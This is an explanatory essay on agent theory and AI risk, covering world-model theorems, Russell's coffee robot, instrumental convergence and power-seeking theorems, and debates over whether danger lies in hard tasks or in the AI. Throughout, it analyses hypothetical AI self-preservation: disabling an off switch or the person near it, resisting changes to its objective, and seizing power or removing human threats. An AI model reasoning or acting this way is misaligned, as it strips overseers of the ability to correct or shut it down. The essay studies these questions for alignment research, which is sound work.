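### Reading a model off an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a result that makes no assumption about memory. The environment has a finite number of states and actions, and taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. The agent always sees which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other.

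Each goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching some state eventually or in the next step. The number of sub-goals is the goal's depth. A goal can offer alternatives, as when a maintenance robot has to either carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer. An agent has a failure rate of δ up to depth n if, for every goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable. If the best possible robot would succeed at a goal 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, a robot that meets this standard must succeed at least 72% of the time.

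From the choices of such an agent, and nothing else, one can calculate an estimate P̂ of every transition probability. Its error is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If P is 0.5, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the error bound is √(0.5/90), or about 0.07. Raising the depth to 10,001 lowers it to about 0.007. Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 must encode the probability to within about 0.07 if it maintains that rate up to a depth of 1,001. The bound is looser relative to the probability when events are rare. For an event with a probability of 0.01, the first agent's error could be as large as 0.015, which is more than the probability.

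The proof uses either-or goals. Imagine a door that opens on 30% of pushes, and a robot that has to push it ten times. Before it starts, the robot presses either a red button, which means it succeeds if the door opens at most k times, or a blue button, which means it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. It can't influence the door, so the best it can do is pick the likelier outcome. Red has a 38% chance of success when k is 2 and a 65% chance when k is 3. A perfect robot therefore switches from blue to red at 3, and anyone watching the buttons can infer that the door opens about three times in ten.

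An imperfect robot may switch a little early or late. With a failure rate of 0.4, it could already press red when k is 2, because 38% is more than 0.6 times 62%. More pushes make the estimate more precise, because the share of pushes that open the door varies less.

Pursuing these goals is much like answering questions about probabilities, so the theorem is less surprising than its title suggests. An agent that reliably picks the likelier alternative must in some sense have the information to do so. But ordinary decisions often have the same form, such as the robot's choice between attempting a repair and looking for an engineer. The proof also requires far less than competence at every possible goal, since about n well-chosen goals are enough to estimate one transition.

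### Imperfect agents and short-sighted ones

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents had learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps, and all of them failed completely at some goals, so the error bound guaranteed nothing. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a fairly low average error when the agents had enough experience:

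| Maximum goal depth | Error after 500 steps | Error after 2,000 steps | Error after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Increasing the depth beyond 50 hardly helped, probably because the agents' own estimates were no more accurate. In 10,000 random steps, an agent tries each action in each state about 100 times. An estimate of a 20% probability from 100 tries is typically off by about 0.03.

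Richens and colleagues built these agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it. The experiment therefore shows that the method can extract a model the agent already has. It doesn't test whether an agent designed without a model would acquire one.

Agents that care only about the next state don't need a world model. A gambler who gets one pull on either of two slot machines has to know which machine pays out more often, but not how often either one does. Richens and colleagues proved that the choices of even a perfect agent of this kind reveal nothing about any transition probability, because any choice would be equally good in a world where all actions have the same effects. In such a world, a given transition could have any probability from 0 to 1.

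### Chance, hidden states and memory

The original proof covers only agents that never choose at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended it to agents that sometimes do, as long as δ is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin between red and blue always achieves at least half the best possible success rate, yet nothing can be learned from its choices. Randomness also weakens the guarantee. With P at 0.5, a depth of 101 and δ at 0.1, the largest possible error rises from about 0.07 to 0.12.

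Cifuentes also showed that simpler goals are enough. "At most three openings in ten pushes" covers 176 sequences of successes and failures, but a goal can offer just two, such as one push that opens the door or several pushes in a row that don't. If the door opens 30% of the time, three failures in a row (34%) are more likely than one opening, and four in a row (24%) are less likely. If a robot always picks the more likely sequence, we can infer from these two choices that the probability of opening is between about 28% and 32%.

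The theorem still holds if the agent can't tell which state it is in. A robot to which every state looks the same will eventually reach all of them by wandering at random. The goals in the proof have no time limit, so wandering works as well as any other method, and the robot needs its knowledge only for the first choice between red and blue. It could achieve its goal without finding out that it had. Cifuentes notes that the result fails if the goals concern what the robot observes instead of the true state, and that it might fail if delay carried a penalty. Small changes to the problem can therefore change what every good solution has to encode.

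In other cases the agent can see its position but doesn't know the rules. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, studied agents that must learn from experience which of several environments they are in. Suppose two environments require different actions in the same state. Yamin and colleagues proved that a nearly optimal agent's memory must differ between the two environments if nearly optimal agents are likely to reach that state and the wrong action there hurts performance enough. If one action works well in both, the memory needn't differ.

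They tested this in a simulated corridor that leads to a fork, where the agent has to go up or down. In one version of the environment the up and down controls are swapped, and nobody tells the agent which version it is in. Agents without memory reached the right end only 19% of the time, below the 50% that guessing would have given, because they often dithered at the fork. Agents with memory succeeded 75% to 88% of the time. A simple classifier couldn't detect from these agents' internal states whether the controls were swapped when they first arrived at the fork, because they had had no chance to find out. After they had tried one arm and come back, the classifier was right at least 97% of the time.

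An agent in this setting acts only on its goal and its memory, so the difference in memory has to change what it does. This result is stronger than showing that an observer could recover the information, but it covers only one fact about the controls. To show that memory also contains the transition probabilities, Yamin and colleagues had to assume that the memory is good enough to predict how well each action would do on a range of extra test goals.

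### Competence that covers only part of the world

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object that real agents are good at some things and bad at others. They proved that an imperfect agent that ignores its history will exceed any given failure rate below 1 on some goal, though that goal may be very deep. Small shortfalls multiply over long tasks, so an agent that is 99% as likely as the best one to complete each of 100 independent stages is only about 37% as likely to complete them all. Richens and colleagues require competence only up to a chosen depth, so the two results are compatible. But if the agent's failure rate rises with depth, asking about deeper goals won't sharpen the estimate indefinitely.

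Lu and colleagues instead guarantee accuracy separately for each transition where the agent does well. With goals of depth 100, their method guaranteed an error of at most 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 under the earlier formula. But deciding which transitions qualify requires knowing each transition's true probability, or a good estimate of it. In a simulated maze, an agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both were at transitions that had qualified. When the researchers put a pen and paper at transitions that had not qualified, it often got stuck in loops.

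Lu and colleagues proved that if an agent does badly enough on a set of goals, we can construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour would count as competent. The agent may believe that false model, or it may know the truth and plan badly, and we can't tell which from its behaviour alone.

### Encoding a model and using one

Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they proved only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. A huge table listing the right action for every goal and situation would satisfy the theorem. An engineer could recover the door's probability by looking up the entries for red and blue, although no entry predicts what the door will do. A robot that simulated ten pushes before choosing a button would make the same choices. If a new door opened 60% of the time, the robot could adapt by changing one number, while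 the table would need new entries for every goal the door affects.

Cifuentes calculates that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so no physical memory could store them all. An agent that handled them all would need something more compact than a table, and a model of the environment is an obvious candidate. This argument is plausible, but like Wentworth's it relies on memory being limited. It also doesn't apply to the small set of goals used in the proof, which would easily fit in a table. Researchers can test whether a network uses a model by altering its internal representations and checking whether its choices change to match, as Gibson and colleagues did with their Markov chains.

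The theorem recovers facts about the world only because it assumes that the agent succeeds in the world. Richens and colleagues note that if we assume only that the agent acts consistently with its own beliefs, the same questions recover those beliefs, whether or not they are true.

Real environments also change, and Richens and Everitt showed in 2024 that agents able to adapt to enough changes in their environment must learn what causes what. An agent can learn from transition probabilities that smoke and fire occur together without learning which causes the other, and in a fixed environment it can plan well without knowing.

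The theorem also implies that if no agent can learn how likely some event is, no agent can be reliably good at the long tasks that depend on it. This limit applies equally to a person, a robot and a neural network, and we can derive it without knowing how any of them works.

None of these results predicts which goals an agent will have. In Richens and colleagues' set-up, somebody gives the agent its goal, and a robot that could repair or wreck the machine on request would need the same world model for both tasks. Theorems about power-seeking, which concern what agents with many different goals would do, need further assumptions.

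## The coffee robot: self-preservation without a survival instinct

An agent can have an accurate model of the world without caring whether anyone switches it off. In 2019 Yann LeCun, an AI researcher then at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in the *Scientific American* article "Don't Fear the Terminator" that AI systems wouldn't care. Their argument rests on a difference in mechanism between animals and AI systems. Animals have a survival instinct because natural selection wired it into their nervous systems. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they don't need such an instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

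LeCun and Zador also pointed to other animals as evidence that intelligence doesn't create a drive to dominate. Orangutans are very intelligent, but they live largely alone and the females don't seek dominance. Males sometimes fight over females, so LeCun and Zador thought dominance had more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

When LeCun shared the article on Facebook, the computer scientist Stuart Russell answered with the example of a robot that fetches coffee. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the exchange. The robot gets a reward only for delivering the coffee. A person nearby might switch it off, and it has a button that disables that person. Its best policy is to press the button, however small the chance that the person would interfere. The robot doesn't need fear, hatred or a built-in wish to survive to do this,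 because it can't deliver coffee once it is off.

Russell didn't have to dispute what LeCun and Zador said about animals. Alex Turner, who was trying to prove theorems on the subject at the time, later noted on the website TurnTrout that even if evolution produces a survival instinct, other things might too.

### What staying on is worth to the robot

Suppose the coffee is worth 1, and there is a 5% chance that someone will switch the robot off before it delivers. The robot can disable the switch first, but doing so uses time or battery power worth c. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected payoff is 0.95. If it disables the switch, it gets 1 − c. The best policy is therefore to disable the switch when c is below 0.05. Russell could say "however small" because c is 0 for pressing the button in his example.

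LeCun first replied that the robot's motive to preserve itself disappears once it has delivered the coffee. He was right, because it then has nothing left to lose. He also thought that motives that come from a task are much weaker than hardwired ones. This one is weak when the task is a single cup, since a 5% chance of shutdown means an average loss of only 0.05 cups. But its strength depends on the task. If the robot has to supply an office with 200 cups, and a shutdown now would lose them all, the same 5% chance means an average loss of 10 cups.

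His main objection was that designers choose the objective. He said that only very stupid people would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, and compared this to building cars without brakes. If the designers keep the robot's body, the kitchen and the person the same but subtract 0.1 from the robot's score for disabling the switch, then disabling it yields 0.9 − c. That is less than 0.95 even if c is zero, so the best policy leaves the switch alone.

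How large does the penalty have to be? If p is the chance of shutdown, V is the value of what the robot would lose and k is the penalty, disabling the switch pays when

pV > c + k

With one cup of coffee at stake, a penalty of 0.1 for disabling the switch is enough if the chance of shutdown is at most 10%. But if the person has definitely decided to switch the robot off, leaving the switch alone yields nothing and disabling it yields 0.9 − c, so the penalty fails when someone wants to use the switch. A penalty above 1 would work for a single cup at any chance of shutdown, but not for 200 cups.

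A penalty also covers only the actions it describes. Zador suggested that an all-powerful robot wouldn't need to kill anyone, since it could put an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. Russell replied that we also want to avoid a robot that nobody can switch off.

Zador made a better point when he questioned whether attacking people is the best solution. People might retaliate or build other robots to protect themselves, and either would increase c. Russell answered that pressing the button was the best solution to the problem he had defined. Zador compared this to solving X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638, which is correct but not the natural answer. Russell had shown that self-preservation can arise without an instinct, but not that most real robots would face a problem like his.

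LeCun also expected people to correct bad objectives as problems appeared, much as they use education and laws to correct each other. He gave the example of Facebook, which had stopped maximising clicks. Russell thought this supported his own view, because Facebook had first given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people. LeCun considered it an ordinary mistake that people had fixed. But a robot whose objective is to deliver coffee may also have a reason to stop people from changing that objective, since it might deliver less coffee afterwards. People therefore can't rely on correction as much when a system is able to resist it.

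The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who moderated, concluded that the dispute came down to whether people could give machines the right values. He suspected that LeCun and Zador would accept a 99.9% chance of success and that Russell would not.

In the coffee example, the problem sets the value of preventing shutdown at 0.05 for a robot rewarded only for coffee. The designers decide whether to reward anything else and how easily the robot can reach the switch. The calculation also assumes that the robot finds the best policy, and a robot that had never learned what the switch does would leave it alone. LeCun pointed out that the systems of 2019 were trained in advance and then carried out their tasks without considering the objective, so they couldn't plan to prevent shutdown. This objection is weaker now. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes systems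 in which a language model plans how to achieve a user's goal, and software carries out the plan and adjusts it along the way.

### Instrumental convergence

Russell's argument applies to many goals besides coffee. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that AI systems with very different goals would try to survive, keep their goals, improve themselves and acquire resources. Bostrom (2012) called this the instrumental convergence thesis: agents with many different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones, because these help achieve almost any goal. For example, an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible should avoid having its goal changed to wanting as few as possible.

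Bostrom combined this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If both are true, we might be able to predict some of what an intelligent agent will do without knowing its final goal.

People still debate the idea in similar terms. When Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) asked the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton whether the language model Claude has a survival instinct, he answered that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to create subgoals would see the need to survive. In Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry objects that instrumental convergence treats AI too much like an evolved organism, and that people can design systems whose goals are conditional and under outside control. The first objection doesn't answer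 Russell, whose robot resembles an organism only in that it has to keep working to achieve its goal. The second is serious, as the penalty in the coffee example shows.

### Counting goals

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) provided a way to count goals, which we need to say that staying on helps with "most" of them. Imagine a robot at a fork. If it goes left, it shuts down permanently. If it goes right, it reaches a junction where it can choose one of three rooms and stay there permanently. If we draw rewards for these end states independently from the same distribution, each of the four is equally likely to have the highest reward. A robot that maximizes the reward of its end state should therefore go right for three quarters of reward assignments.

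This doesn't depend on how we draw the rewards. We can assign any four different numbers to the four end states in 24 ways. The highest number falls on shutdown in 6 of them and on one of the rooms in the other 18. Turner and colleagues use "most" in this sense, counting over all the ways to swap a goal's rewards between states.

They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. For a state s, it is

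POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the most reward the agent can collect from s onwards, R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and E is the average over possible reward assignments. The discount rate γ is how much a reward one step later counts compared with the same reward now. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, because the robot can only get the one reward there, which averages 1/2. The junction has a power of 3/4, because the robot can choose the highest of three such rewards, which averages 3/4.

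The robot's choice also depends on its patience. If γ is zero, it compares only the rewards of the shutdown state and the junction, and each is equally likely to be higher. The three rooms make no difference because the robot doesn't look that far ahead.

Turner and colleagues cite LeCun and Zador for the suspicion that worries about power-seeking come from imagining AI as human. They prove that the layout of the environment can give rise to a tendency to avoid shutdown. Like Russell, however, they assume an agent that always finds the best policy.

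Turner and Tadepalli (2022) dropped this assumption in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They call a decision-maker retargetable if changing a setting, such as its goal, can redirect it from one outcome to others. One of their toy examples is a rule with a setting from 1 to 6, which gives outcome A if the setting is 1 and outcome B otherwise. The rule doesn't maximise anything, but five of its six settings lead to B. Shutdown leaves an agent only one outcome, while staying on leaves it several. So if most settings of a retargetable agent lead to the larger set of outcomes, most settings lead it to stay on.

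Turner and Tadepalli also describe a "stubborn" decision-maker that picks A at every setting. A robot that accepted shutdown whatever its task would be stubborn in this sense, so the result wouldn't apply to it. The theorem covers many procedures, from perfect optimisation to choosing at random, but engineers could still try to build one that it doesn't cover.

Turner has since become much more critical of the original result. In a 2023 note added to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a blog post about the result, he called the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He argued that the post gives an unrealistic picture of reward, since a network trained with rewards won't necessarily try to maximise them. He thought the later work with Tadepalli treated rewards more realistically.

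### From useful to catastrophic

Even if power would help an agent, the agent may not pursue it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

- **Goal Realization:** certain things, such as power, would help with a wide range of goals.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
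- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Few people seek power when it would greatly harm others, and hardly anyone seeks to rule the world. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly objects that arguments for instrumental convergence tend to involve an imagined agent with one overriding goal. The coffee robot is dangerous partly because it cares only about coffee.

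Thorstad also argues that Turner and colleagues' theorem supports a weaker claim than the argument for catastrophe needs. They define gaining power as getting into a better position to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. An agent that wants to save the whales can seek power in this sense without harming anyone. Turner and colleagues conjectured that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but Thorstad finds little argument for this.

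He also objects to how the theorem counts. Suppose we replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states that the robot can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. If Dreamland has ten states and the other path still has three rooms, Dreamland has ten of the 13 places where the robot could end up. By the same reasoning as before, 77% of reward assignments now favour entering Dreamland.

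Thorstad says defenders can accept this result, which would give engineers an easy way to make AI safe. Or they can reply that a sensible agent would see little difference between Dreamland and shutdown, but then the number of states was never a good guide to behaviour. This is a strong objection to using the theorem as a forecast, because nobody has a method for working out which differences between end states an unknown agent would care about.

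Dreamland does less damage to Russell's argument, which doesn't depend on counting states. A robot can't deliver coffee while it is in Dreamland, however many states Dreamland contains. Any goal that requires the robot to keep acting in the outside world gives it the same reason to stay out of Dreamland.

Thorstad's third objection is that swapping an agent's rewards tells us little about the actual agent. Suppose designers give shutdown a reward of 1 and each of the three rooms a reward of 0. Moving the 1 to any of the rooms produces a robot that avoids shutdown. Three of the four possible robots therefore avoid shutdown, but it doesn't follow that the designers were lucky to get the one that accepts it. Thorstad compares this to his own preference for helping an old lady across the street over robbing her. Listing the many ways to blackmail or murder her doesn't make it any more likely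 that he would have grown up wanting to do them. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad made the related complaint that the theorems assume almost nothing about the designers, although we want to know what will happen given the designers' choices.

This is close to LeCun's view, and Thorstad knows it depends on training going reasonably well. He describes an agent that was supposed to minimise the number of visibly dry tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head. Russell imagined a machine that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so it can run more trials. Thorstad thinks more capable systems are much less likely to make such mistakes. When he put Russell's example to GPT-4o, it refused to cause the tumours and gave sensible moral reasons. The refusal shows that a language model can recognise a bad way to pursue a goal, but it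 is weaker evidence of what a model would do when acting on its own. Shutdown experiments test that better.

### An agent with random desires

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, grants defenders much of what Thorstad disputes. He imagines Sia, a superintelligent agent whose desires we know nothing about, and treats its desires as a random draw from all possible desires. We can't infer how strongly Sia wants one possible future from how strongly it wants another. Gallow then asks what we should expect Sia to choose if it always acts rationally on those desires.

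For any two options in a one-off decision, even survival and destruction, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. But Gallow found three biases when there are more options or when one choice leads to another.

Sia tends to favour options that leave less to chance. Suppose two options each have a guaranteed outcome, while a third is a coin toss between two other outcomes. The value of the coin toss is the average of its two outcomes' values, so it is less likely to be very high or very low. If Sia's desires follow a bell curve, the coin toss is the best option about 30% of the time, and each of the others about 35%. Gallow doesn't think this tendency favours gaining resources or self-improvement, since both can have unpredictable results.

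Sia also tends to keep its desires, at least in many simple decisions, because a future self with different desires might choose something that Sia doesn't want now. This agrees with Bostrom, although *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

The third bias is towards options that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia sees one of five prizes each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. The first prize is Sia's favourite only a fifth of the time, so Sia usually waits. This resembles Turner and colleagues' result, but Gallow denies that it amounts to a drive to survive. In one of his examples, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Playing roulette can lead to more choices later, so Sia is more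 likely to pick it.

Gallow's example works because no choices follow the safe option. Outside such a game, staying alive usually leaves more choices open than risking death does. But he is right that the answer depends on the decision as well as on the agent's rationality. He adds that a useful thing may not be worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him with his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. If Sia only wanted to bring someone milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would delay the delivery.

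### What the defenders reply

Tarsney agrees with the critics that nobody had given a satisfactory general proof that agents will seek power by default. He tries to keep what is right in the idea by defining one position as more powerful than another if it lets an agent bring about everything the other does and more. Survival roughly meets this standard, because an agent that survives can do nothing, with the same result as if it had been destroyed, and can usually do other things as well. An agent with random goals is therefore more likely to choose survival than destruction, and may give up something or take some risk to survive.

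This seems to contradict Gallow's result for one-off decisions, but Gallow and Tarsney make different assumptions about what an agent can care about. Gallow allows Sia to care about how an outcome comes about, so doing nothing while alive and being destroyed count as different futures. In Tarsney's main model, the two can have the same outcome. The designers' penalty in the coffee example creates a preference of the kind Gallow allows, because the robot then cares about whether it disabled the switch as well as about the coffee. Tarsney suggests that if we know nothing about such preferences, an agent is no more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it. Such preferences might then make power-seeking harder to predict without removing the overall tendency.

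Tarsney also proves that we can't rank every pair of positions by power in a way that predicts what agents with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent has two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that wants only one particular outcome has a 1/3 chance of getting it with the first option and a 1/2 chance with the second. An agent that would accept any outcome except one is certain to get an acceptable outcome with the first option and has a 5/6 chance with the second. Which option is more likely to be chosen therefore depends on which kind of agent is more common.

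The difficulty shrinks when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, which would let it bring about almost any outcome it liked. Such power would attract agents with nearly any goal, unless they expected to do well without it or the attempt was very costly. In a world with many competing agents, where nobody can get close to absolute power, Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may predict much less. He also points out that we would have plenty to worry about if there were even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power. But he makes no claim that real AI systems will have anything like random goals, so the theorems can't supply that figure. (Success-conditioned convergence, a separate thesis of Turner's, concerns plans that achieve a hard goal.)

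Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that some of the traditional arguments may fail if we know nothing about an AI's goals, and that an agent can want power without wanting to destroy everyone else, as most countries do. But they point out that countries deter one another because their strength is comparable, and humans might not be able to deter a superintelligent AI.

Cappelen and colleagues suggest strengthening the argument by saying more about the AI's surroundings. Developers might keep destroying AI systems to replace them with better ones, take the products of their work and frustrate most of their goals. Cappelen and colleagues would then estimate the chance that an AI seeks power and self-preservation, the chance that humans treat it very badly, and the chance of catastrophe if both happen. Multiplying chances of 50%, 25% and 40%, for example, would give a 5% chance of catastrophe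 by this route. They regard instrumental convergence as one consideration among several, so for their purposes it need only lower the chance of successful alignment by a few percentage points.

In the coffee example, harsher treatment means a higher chance of shutdown. If people switch off half of all robots before they deliver, preventing shutdown is worth 0.5 to the robot instead of 0.05, and a penalty of 0.1 is no longer enough to deter it when the switch is easy to disable. This defence still doesn't require a survival instinct, but it needs a forecast of how people will treat their machines.

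## Dangerous plans and behaviourist wanting: is the risk in the task or in the AI?

The coffee robot's reason to disable its switch depended on its reward, what it would lose by disabling the switch, and its ability to find the best policy. Two arguments from 2023 are meant to need fewer assumptions. The first is that most ways of doing something very hard are dangerous, whoever does it. The second is that any AI that can finish long, difficult tasks will behave as though it wants things, whatever goes on inside it. Both come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers mostly expect advanced AI to end in disaster.

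### A random plan that works

Rob Bensinger (2023), in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, imagines drawing a plan at random from all the plans anyone could write in a formal language, with shorter plans more likely to come up. We know only that the plan would achieve something far beyond present human ability, such as running a fast working copy of a human brain on a computer. Bensinger thinks that carrying it out would almost certainly kill everyone, for three reasons:

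- Doing something that hard usually takes knowledge and technology that could also do many other dangerous things.
- A plan is more likely to succeed if it includes gathering resources and removing threats.
- Humans are both a resource and a threat. An AI could use our bodies, food and water for something else, and we could build a rival AI.

Bensinger concludes that the danger is "in the task itself" and doesn't come from anything mysterious about agents or self-awareness. If that is right, restricting an AI to giving advice doesn't remove the danger, because a deadly plan is just as deadly when humans carry it out.

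Alex Turner later gave the name "success-conditioned convergence" to the thesis that most plans that achieve a hard goal are dangerous. Instrumental convergence is about most *goals*, so someone could accept that most goals give an AI a reason to gain power and still think that most plans for curing a particular disease are harmless.

One of Bensinger's readers asked why deadly plans should dominate a draw that favours short ones, since taking over the world adds many steps. Suppose each extra binary digit halves a plan's chance of being drawn, and a deadly plan is 20 digits longer than a safe one. The safe plan is then about a million times more likely to be drawn. Even if the safe plan works only 10% of the time and the deadly plan 90%, a successful draw is over 100,000 times more likely to be the safe plan. For Bensinger to be right, deadly plans must be numerous enough or short enough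 to make up the difference.

Another reader agreed that most short plans would be terrible, but only because they would be something like "run this program and do what it tells you", where the program turns into an extremely powerful AI. Bensinger replied that this just adds a step to how a random plan destroys the world. But the reader had a point, because an argument that powerful AI is dangerous shouldn't rely on plans that are dangerous because they build one.

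### What the world fixes and what the AI fixes

In a 2026 reply, Turner accepts part of the argument, that the world determines which plans can work. Suppose someone is in a long hallway with a one-way door at each end, one to a room of apples and the other to a room of bananas. They can't eat both fruits within the next minute, whatever they think or want.

The world also determines how much of its chance of success an AI has to give up to be safe, which Turner calls the alignment tax. If the best plan overall has a 90% chance of working and the best safe plan has a 70% chance, the tax is 20 percentage points. The tax was five points for the coffee robot, which had a 5% chance of being shut down.

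Neither figure tells us which plan the AI will choose. For that we also need a rule for choosing, and Turner thinks that people who place the danger in the task are quietly assuming this one:

chosen plan = argmax over all plans p of P(success | p)

This means the AI picks the plan most likely to succeed, which in the example is the 90% plan. An AI that first throws out every dangerous plan takes the 70% plan and fails more often. Both AIs face the same world and the same task, so the difference in their choices must come from the AIs themselves.

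The danger would lie entirely in the task only if no safe plan existed, as in Turner's example of torturing everyone forever. If safe plans worked just as well as dangerous ones, any danger would come from the AI. Bensinger's claim falls between these extremes, since he says that the vast majority of successful plans, but not all, are dangerous.

A claim about "most plans" still needs a rule, because there is no neutral way to count plans. "Most" has to mean most according to some distribution, and weighting plans by length is one choice among many. An AI that hates lying and an AI that hates people would produce very different plans for the same task. To predict what an AI will do from a count of plans, we have to assume that it selects plans in roughly the way we counted them.

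Turner calls everything that affects an AI's choice of action its "psychology", which is broader than mechanism in Marr's sense. A commenter noted that Turner uses the term to describe how likely the AI is to follow each policy, not its internal computations. We can describe an AI as discarding dangerous plans without knowing anything about its circuits, and two machines with entirely different internals could both do so. Bensinger's claim is still sound at the computational level: if the plan most likely to succeed is dangerous, any AI that maximises its chance of success will choose a dangerous plan, whatever its mechanism. But Turner's reply shows that "maximises its chance of success" is a premise about the AI, and an engineer might be able to make it false.

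Turner does leave room for a weaker conjecture. Training an AI very hard to succeed might tend to produce one that chooses dangerous plans, partly because there are so many of them. Companies might also prefer to sell AIs that succeed more often. Either process would push AIs towards the predicted outcome, which is the role natural selection plays in Fisher's argument. But we can't establish these claims about training and markets from the space of plans alone.

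### Gas in two containers

Another commenter thought Turner had dismissed counting too quickly. Suppose gas can move freely between two equal containers, and someone closes the door between them. The chance that more than 55% of the particles are in the left container is about 14% with 100 particles, about 0.07% with 1,000, and practically zero with the number in a real container. "Hardly any arrangements are that uneven" is a good explanation of why the person will fail to trap 55% on the left. In principle, a device could track the particles and work the door fast enough to let them through in one direction only, but the explanation still holds when nobody has such a device.

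In the same way, "most plans that work are deadly" could be a good first explanation of why a real AI's plan kills people, even though an AI could in principle choose differently. The commenter claimed only that Turner hadn't shown that AI is unlike the gas. Turner answered that it was still wrong to blame the plans themselves rather than the way we generate them.

The commenter's point about explanation and Turner's point about what the explanation assumes are both right. Counting arrangements works for a gas because its particles keep moving and colliding, which mixes them so thoroughly that no kind of arrangement is favoured for long. This mixing is part of the mechanism, but it happens in nearly all gases, and physicists have tested its consequences many times. Nobody has shown that training an AI mixes plans in a comparable way.

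AI development would resemble the gas if systems with different designs and training kept arriving at the same dangerous plans for hard tasks, and if training against those plans helped only on tasks similar to the training examples. The comparison would fail if modest changes to training reliably produced safe plans, even as the tasks got harder. Researchers could also measure the alignment tax by comparing success rates with and without a safety constraint. Results on easy tasks wouldn't show whether Bensinger's claim is true, because it is about very hard ones. A safeguard would also have to be extremely reliable. If it has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of missing each dangerous plan, an AI that generates 1,000 of them has a 63% chance of getting at least one past it.

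Human planning isn't like the gas. As one of Bensinger's readers pointed out, people have carried out many plans without killing everyone, and the builders of the first atomic bomb checked that it wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. Bensinger thinks this is because human plans have been weak, or have come from brains with a shared human psychology. If he is right about the psychology, something in the mechanism can select against deadly plans.

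So Bensinger needs to show that AIs will lack anything that does the same job. He argues explicitly that current methods are heading towards systems whose plans resemble random draws more than the plans of a civilisation of brilliant humans, though he admits in a footnote that neither comparison is very accurate. The three reasons for thinking plans dangerous concern the problem, but the forecast depends on the premise about current methods, which concerns the mechanism.

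The AI researcher Quintin Pope disputed this premise, arguing that any learning process, including human learning, can be described as drawing from *some* distribution, so Bensinger has to say how the distribution for AI differs from ours and why the difference is dangerous. Pope also thought that training on human data gives networks somewhat human-like tendencies. Another commenter cited research suggesting that ordinary training favours much the same networks as repeatedly picking random weights until the error is low. That wouldn't prove Bensinger right, because picking a random network that predicts human writing well is different from picking a random plan. The writing the network had to predict shapes the plans it will suggest.

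Bensinger had anticipated the appeal to human data and replied that a system can model humans without being like them, just as a weather model doesn't have to be a cloud. Evidence that separately trained networks represent things in similar ways can't settle this. Even a commenter who considers language models "extremely human" accepted that two agents with exactly the same model of the world could make very different plans if they had different rewards.

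### Wanting without feelings

The second argument, by Nate Soares of MIRI, concerns long tasks full of surprises. Suppose a project has 50 steps, and each has a 10% chance of running into an obstacle. A system that stops at the first obstacle finishes only 0.5% of the time. One that gets round 95% of obstacles finishes 78% of the time. To succeed, a system has to return to the same target whenever something knocks it off course.

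Soares says that a system "wants" an outcome in a behaviourist sense if it reaches that outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles. A blender doesn't want to blend apples, but if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, we might start to talk about its goals without knowing what caused this behaviour. When Soares wrote in 2023, AI systems were bad at long projects and didn't seem to want much. He thought these were nearly the same fact, so he expected wanting and skill at long projects to increase together.

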